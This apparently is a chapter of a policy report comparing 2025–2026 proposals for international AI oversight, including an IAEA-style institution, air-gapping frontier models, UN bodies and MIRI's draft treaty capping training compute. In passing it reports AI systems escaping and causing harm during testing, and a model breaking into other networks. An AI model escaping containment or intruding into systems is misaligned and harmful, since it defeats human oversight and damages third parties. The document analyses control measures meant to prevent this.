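Those checks work much like an audit. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Each state declares how much uranium and plutonium its facilities hold. Inspectors visit to count, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They aim to detect a loss before it reaches the amount that could make a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. If a state cannot explain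 a discrepancy, the Board can refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The agency cannot close a reactor or punish a government itself. Its inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in 1992, and the Board referred the case to the Security Council the following year. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspections gave other governments years of warning, but those governments had to decide what to do.

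An AI institution could usefully copy two features, on-site inspections and an autonomous statute. Inspectors who enter a facility can discover what its owner would rather not report. Data centres are large and full of equipment that inspectors could count, and a draft treaty to cap AI training relies on chip inspections. An autonomous statute helps inspectors publish unwelcome findings, because no single government can dismiss them or cancel their budget.

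The comparison fails because a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are a computer file that can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy in about 13 minutes. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inspector checking for missing material would find nothing missing.

Capability is also harder to measure than plutonium. A model may do poorly on a test because it lacks the capability or because the testers did not try hard enough to elicit it. Better software built around a model can raise its capability above a threshold months after it passed its tests.

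Private companies run many of the reactors that the IAEA inspects, and inspectors can enter because the companies' governments agreed to let them in. Private ownership of AI is therefore a smaller obstacle than it looks. But governments built the first reactors and bombs and kept their own experts. In AI, companies hold the leading models and most of the test results and employ many of the specialists, so an international institution would depend heavily on the firms it was supposed to check.

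The institution would also have to begin with the most powerful countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, but the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. A similar arrangement for AI would exempt the countries where most frontier developers work.

### A model crosses a threshold

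Suppose the institution exists and its members have agreed on one threshold, which a model crosses if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. A developer in a member state plans to release a new model in three weeks. In ten tests, the model breaks into a practice network twice.

| Step | What the call provides | Decisions it leaves unassigned |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | An institution able to set standards | Who votes on the threshold, and who revises it |
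| Judging the model | Testing before deployment and independent evaluation | Who picks the evaluators, and whose view prevails if the company disagrees |
| Telling other states | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Whether a test result counts as an incident, who must report it and how soon |
| Calling a meeting | An institution able to convene states | Who triggers the meeting, and by what deadline |
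| Acting on the result | Nothing | Who may delay the release, restrict the model or order a shutdown |
| Checking afterwards | An institution able to enable verification | Who may enter the company's premises, and who penalises a breach |

The company argues that a model that fails eight times out of ten has not crossed the threshold. The outside evaluators reply that an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have about an 89% chance of at least one success. Both sides accept the same test results, so more testing would not settle the dispute, and somebody has to decide how much risk the threshold allows.

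Suppose the evaluators prevail and the states meet in the second week. Some want to stop the release, others want the model for their own cyber defences, and they fail to agree. A week later the company may release the model, unless its country's law forbids it. The release goes ahead by default, as at level 6 on the ten-step automation scale, except that nobody at the meeting can veto it.

The opposite default, as in Aguirre's licensing scheme, would keep the model off the market until a named authority approved it. This would protect the public better if the states were slow or divided, but fewer leaders would probably have signed a call that included it. The call is a reasonable first step if governments now negotiate the decisions it leaves open. If they create an institution without settling those decisions, it will be able to do little more than hold an emergency meeting.

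Even a veto over release might come too late, because some of the systems that alarmed the signatories escaped and caused harm while companies were still testing them.

### Other proposals from 2026

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, addressed that earlier moment in an open letter on 13 October. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which is based on a Reuters story, they want frontier models to start out "air-gapped" (cut off from outside networks) and subject to independent oversight. An international body would set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which it would eventually make public. The scientists want organisations to adopt strict containment immediately, without waiting for governments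 to create the body.

This plan is narrower than the Nordic call but easier to check, because an inspector can examine a laboratory's network connections more objectively than a model's abilities. Isolation also works while nobody is watching, like the automatic protective stop on a robot. The important human decision would be when to connect the model to the outside world. The developer should not make that decision alone, since isolation delays its product.

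OpenAI had supported a different arrangement in May. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes a US-led body that would include China. It would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments. OpenAI's version would include the two countries that matter most, neither of which is on the Nordic list. But China has little reason to accept American leadership, and Kenya or Singapore would probably have less influence in it than in a UN institution.

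On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to learn from near misses as well as serious incidents. Agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements could be a starting point, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

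Guterres has welcomed the Nordic call, and his framework could lead to such an institution or do without one. The next day, he told the Security Council that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with humans alone, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That is more precise than anything the call says about a particular decision. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

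The declaration in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists the Nordic call among the efforts it builds on. Developers also promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to set up ways of interrupting them, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) ("Macron brings together governments and technology companies to promote safety"). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the communiqué gives no timetable or penalties.

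France's president, Emmanuel Macron, has suggested a way to enforce such promises. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that companies should have to accept the principles to gain access to markets. Governments could do this without a new agency. In the example, the governments of a group of large markets could bar the developer from selling its model there until it dealt with the test result, even if its home government did nothing, but they could not stop the company from using the model internally.

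### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN already has two AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025. The Panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. IT-Online reports that a week before the first Dialogue, the Panel published a preliminary report warning that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. That Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to governing AI, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

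The Panel can give a small country the same evidence a large one has, which matters when a few companies hold most of the expertise. The Dialogue lets governments, companies, scientists and civil society compare rules and share significant incidents (Global Issues, *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance*, 2025). Before the first meeting, Camelli and de Mooij urged the UN in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) to make the process lead to action.

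The two bodies could help prepare for an institution, but they cannot replace it because neither can impose a standard, enter a laboratory or delay a release. In the example, the Panel could advise governments on where to set the threshold, and the Dialogue could discuss the case afterwards. But the next Dialogue is due in 2027, and the developer intends to release its model in three weeks.

### Absent powers and other objections

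The Nordic institution could monitor little of frontier AI without the United States and China. In September, President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary commitment at the White House, which an opinion article, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, dismisses as self-regulation. Chinese President Xi Jinping had earlier proposed an international framework whose principles include "meaningful human control", according to Common Dreams.

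The two governments moved closer in November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, and that China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America (November 2026).

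China's wording is close to the Nordic principle, so the principle is probably not what keeps it off the list. Outside inspection is harder to accept. The United States and China could each promise to keep humans in control without admitting inspectors, but Norway couldn't use those promises to check what a laboratory in California or Beijing was doing. A bilateral deal with real inspections would still reduce the danger more than a UN institution that neither country joined.

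The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. But Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had signed the Nordic call three weeks earlier. In July, the EU had told the UN that existing frameworks did not yet adequately address AI agents, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*.

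These positions are compatible if Virkkunen meant only risks within the EU. The Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models on the EU market, including the power to impose large fines. But it generally excludes research and testing before a product goes on the market, which is when some of the recent systems escaped. It also cannot require an American or Chinese laboratory to admit inspectors to a project the laboratory never sells in Europe. An international agreement would be most useful in those cases.

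AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the call focuses on the wrong problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that society is losing control of the companies, not of the technology, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* ("Heads of state demand strict control of advanced AI"). He says a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could enforce their existing laws now, including those against computer intrusion, and threaten executives with prison. Governments should enforce these laws whether or not there is a treaty. But prosecution comes after the harm, and a country can prosecute only the companies and people within its reach.

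Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta, distrusts the warnings. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model to automate much of a spying campaign. LeCun replied that companies were scaring people with dubious studies so that freely downloadable models would be regulated out of existence. Large developers could use costly tests to keep out smaller rivals, which is a good reason to have independent evaluators and to base thresholds on capability, regardless of company size. His suspicion is less convincing when a company admits that its own system broke into someone else's, because the admission exposes it to prosecution as well as regulation.

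A more basic doubt is whether anyone can stop a capability from spreading. Other developers may reach the same threshold months later, and one of them may publish its model's weights. Containment would then only delay the spread, but the delay could still be valuable. In the example, three weeks' notice would let software companies, banks and hospitals repair the weaknesses the model had exploited. Convening states may therefore be worthwhile even if they cannot agree to stop the release, provided the company must tell them what it found.

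### How little this changes at work

The Nordic call does not mention workers, employers or jobs. The scientists' letter is about cyberattacks, and OpenAI's proposal is about safety and competition between states. In Barbados, Guterres said that AI was transforming how people work, but his framework is about the risks of powerful models. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, from the earlier AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, included the future of work among its priorities, but only as a general aim.

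Software that flags slow warehouse pickers will probably never meet a threshold set for frontier models. The proposed institution would leave dismissals, shifts and discipline to national law and union contracts, even if it worked perfectly. The ILO is still the international body that supervises states on these matters.

The proposals could affect workplaces indirectly. An employer could buy an AI agent that independent experts had tested, and check a public registry for what had gone wrong elsewhere. The Paris Call's promise of ways to interrupt a model also creates a practical problem. If a developer shuts down a dangerous model the day before payday, every company that uses it to prepare payroll needs someone who can do the job without it.

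## A draft treaty to cap AI training: who would decide and inspect

The Nordic call leaves open who could stop a dangerous model or enter a laboratory to look for one. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, have drafted a fifteen-article agreement that names somebody for almost every such decision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people can do so safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

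### The case for a halt

Scher and colleagues think developers will probably build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable. A superintelligent system would endanger everybody wherever it appeared, so the halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

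They also want governments to act early, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models.

A reader can accept the danger without accepting the treaty. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also calls for a treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book gives much less argument for the treaty, and for adopting it now, than for the existence of the danger. Scher and colleagues supply some of the missing argument by opposing milder measures, such as a shorter pause, but their main reason is that nobody can be sure those measures would work.

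### Counting operations and chips

The draft treaty measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without approval. Developers need approval to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the draft prohibits training above 10²⁴. Further training of a model that predates the agreement may use at most 10²³ FLOP.

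These limits are strict. The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a thousandth of the cap that Aguirre proposed, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the ceiling allows. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Owners must register any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and accept monitoring of it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Chips count as one cluster if they sit in the same place, share a fast network or work on a task together.

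Suppose a university in Brazil has two servers with eight H100s each. It does not have to register them, because 16 chips do not exceed the limit. Using 8-bit numbers doubles a chip's speed, but chips do useful work only about half the time during training, so each averages roughly 989 trillion operations a second. A five-day run on all 16 uses about 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP and needs no permission. A run longer than 7.3 days would pass 10²² FLOP, and the university would have to report it before starting.

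If the university buys a third server, it will have 24 chips and must register them. A 20-day training run on all 24 would use about 4.1 × 10²² FLOP and need approval. The 24 chips would take 16 months to reach the prohibited level. The original 16 chips would take two years, which is why Scher and colleagues are willing to leave clusters of that size unmonitored.

Training computation is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. Cohere, which develops AI models, objects in *The Limits of Thresholds* that other factors also affect what a model can do and how much risk it poses. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability itself, but nobody can measure that before training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this uncertainty as a reason for setting the thresholds low. With low thresholds, inspectors will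 spend much of their time on harmless models.

### Why the draft restricts research too

Like Aguirre's cap, these thresholds would lose their effect as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an equally capable language model falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need a hundredth of that in about four years, and the Brazilian university could train it in a week on chips that nobody monitors.

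The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research into better AI chips and into training across scattered sites. It permits work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. A division of the new international body would decide which research is restricted.

Some of this research is very hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are worth pursuing.

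Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold saving in computation would take at least 42 years instead of four. The halt's designers would then have the decades they want, but one unexpected discovery could eliminate much of that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

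### Two governments and a technical body

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its only initial members, and both would have to agree before it could act. The Council would appoint a Director-General to run the Coalition Technical Body, whose divisions would track chips, check what people use them for, control research and evaluate new models. Other countries could join the agreement, and the Council could invite some of them to its discussions or admit them as Council members.

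| Decision | Who takes it | If they disagree or do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Change a training threshold | The Technical Body, subject to a veto by either government | The old threshold stays |
| Change a threshold in an emergency | The Director-General | The change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it |
| Start a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, in writing | The run cannot start |
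| Permit an exception, such as a large medical model | The Technical Body, if the Director-General considers it safe, subject to a veto by either government | The ordinary limits apply |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Both governments | No inspection takes place |
| Sell chip-making machines to another member | Both governments | No sale takes place |
| Attack a site that is developing superintelligence | Any member state | The Council reviews the attack afterwards |

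Approving a training run is the clearest human decision point in the draft. The developer must hand over its code and an estimate of the computation, and let the Technical Body's staff examine the training data under supervision. The inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. If the results look worrying during training, the Technical Body can order a pause.

An earlier version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, treated 30 days of silence from the international agency as approval, although the agency could extend its review. That resembles level 6 on the ten-step automation scale, while the newer draft, which requires explicit approval, resembles level 5. Waiting for approval is safer when inspectors are overworked, but it lets either government stall another country's research for reasons unrelated to safety. The inspectors have no deadline,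 and the draft does not require them to explain a refusal. Brazil could complain to the Council, where the government that refused would have a veto.

The unanimity rule prevents a single government from relaxing the limits, but it also makes them hard to tighten. For example, the Director-General might discover that a new method makes training with 10²³ FLOP dangerous and lower the ceiling at once. If China or the United States withholds its approval, the old ceiling returns after 30 days, even though the method still exists.

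The rule is weakest for inspections of suspected secret sites, which the draft calls challenge inspections. A government hiding a data centre could veto the inspection, whereas in the earlier version a majority of a 15-member council could have ordered it. Scher and colleagues now rely more on American and Chinese intelligence services, which would receive everything the Technical Body learns. A veto would arouse suspicion, but an intelligence service would then have to establish from outside what an inspector could have quickly seen on site.

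If both governments approve, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. During that time, officials from other member states may watch the site and search vehicles and people leaving it. Both the host and the country that requested the inspection must accept the inspectors. No country has to allow more than 20 of these inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit. A day is probably too short to remove a thousand chips unnoticed, but long enough to delete the files that show what the chips were used for.

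The most serious decision, whether to attack a facility, requires the least agreement. Any member could sabotage or bomb a facility if it had credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence there. It should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, and it must publish its reasons and stop when the threat ends. The Council can penalise an unjustified attack, but the United States or China could block a penalty against itself. States already attack facilities they fear, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in 2025, and Scher and colleagues argue that stating the conditions openly will deter violations and limit abuse. Even so, under the draft, a single government could misread a satellite image and start a war.

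### Finding the chips

Inspectors can check only the chips they know about. The draft's schedule for locating existing clusters starts with the largest, because these could reach the prohibited level soonest.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
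| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The targets closely match the time that each size of cluster would need, but they differ from the text of the agreement, which gives countries 120 days to register every covered cluster, including the smallest.

Large data centres are easy to find. A hundred thousand H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts, as much as a small city, and the power lines are visible in satellite images. Sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts and would fit unnoticed in an ordinary office building. To find smaller clusters, investigators would depend on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum by member states. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. The uncertainty about 1,000 matters most, since someone with a hidden cluster of that size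 could break the ban in under two weeks. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

New chips are easier to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. The Technical Body would track each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

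Once the chips are there, inspectors have to distinguish training from ordinary use. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so connecting them with slow cables can prevent training. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work. If the Technical Body decides these checks are inadequate, the owner must switch the chips off, just as the standards for industrial robots make stopping the default when safeguards fail.

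### What employers could still use

An employer could keep using any model trained before the agreement, however powerful, as long as it ran on permitted chips. The draft also doesn't restrict prompts, so people could keep finding better ways to instruct an old model. A company could adapt such a model to its own documents without asking permission if this took less than 10²² FLOP.

The treaty would bar anyone from training a larger successor to today's general-purpose chatbots and agents. A hospital could still freely develop a small specialised model to read scans, and the makers of medical systems and self-driving vehicles could apply for an exception even above 10²⁴. A general-purpose model for humanoid robots would be a harder case, because the research that improves it might also advance general AI.

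The draft treaty limits how capable new AI systems can become. Unlike Tool AI proposals, it does not limit what existing systems may do on their own, so a warehouse could let an existing AI agent dismiss order pickers unless labour law prevented it.

The promise to leave existing AI alone may not last. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that current models were not clearly able to bring superintelligence much closer by doing research themselves. They accept that if a model could largely automate AI development, governments would have to control its use too. Scher now expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Scher's list of 28 ways to verify a research ban includes monitoring what people ask models to do. Under such monitoring, an employer that uses an agent for payroll or medical records would have to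 trust the monitors with confidential data.

### Doubts and objections

Scher and colleagues believed their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but that more efficient training methods could undermine it later. They concede that the political will does not exist, and suggest starting with joint declarations, hotlines and notice of large training runs. The agreement on "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after the Shenzhen talks falls well short of a ceiling on training.

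Domestic politics could undo even a modest threshold. President Biden introduced the first one in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A treaty would be harder to abandon because a country that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. But nobody could easily force the United States or China to comply. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which each country installs switches that can permanently shut down the other's data centres. A country that withdrew could then lose its data centres, but a hacker who gained control of the switches could do enormous damage.

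*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asks whether states would accept the monitoring that verification requires. The draft treaty allows resident auditors in some organisations, interviews with researchers and records of where they work. Scher's list adds lie detectors and software on researchers' computers, though Scher acknowledges that some of the listed methods may prove undesirable. Resident auditors would be a familiar measure, because American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. Tracking thousands of people because of what they know is more troubling, especially in a country without independent courts.

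Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would threaten freedom more than inspections do. That is a fair answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it does not explain why only two governments should hold vetoes. The Council could amend the agreement without the other members' consent, and those members would get access to chips but no vote. A small council can act quickly, and no agreement would work without these two countries. But a few rotating seats for other countries, with a vote on exceptions and inspections, would give them more reason to trust the result.

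Like Aguirre's limit, the halt would delay useful AI, but possibly for much longer. On the same illustrative assumption that more capable systems could prevent 1% of deaths, a 30-year halt would leave 18 million deaths unprevented, compared with three million for a five-year delay. Exceptions for medical AI would reduce the number of these deaths.

Some people who also want to slow AI down object that safety researchers need capable models, both to study and to help with the work. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the safety problem, and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it. Neither side can prove its case in advance, which is a good reason to make exceptions for safety experiments easy to obtain. The draft allows such exceptions, but either government can veto them.

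### A shared project instead of a halt

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of countries build advanced AI together. It would base the project on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and China could join later. Members would need the project's permission to train other models above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI ceiling. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Releasing a model or choosing its basic aims would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

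The plan gives American leaders more reason to join, since their country would keep most of its lead and share the cost. It also gives smaller partners some protection, because every founding member's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. But work would continue until someone decided to stop it, and the people holding the switches would have to recognise the danger in time. China might also prefer to race against a project in which it had so little say. Forethought, a research organisation, presents the plan as unfinished and worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. The choice between the two designs depends largely on whether people can learn to control superintelligence while building it, which Scher and colleagues think is too dangerous to try.
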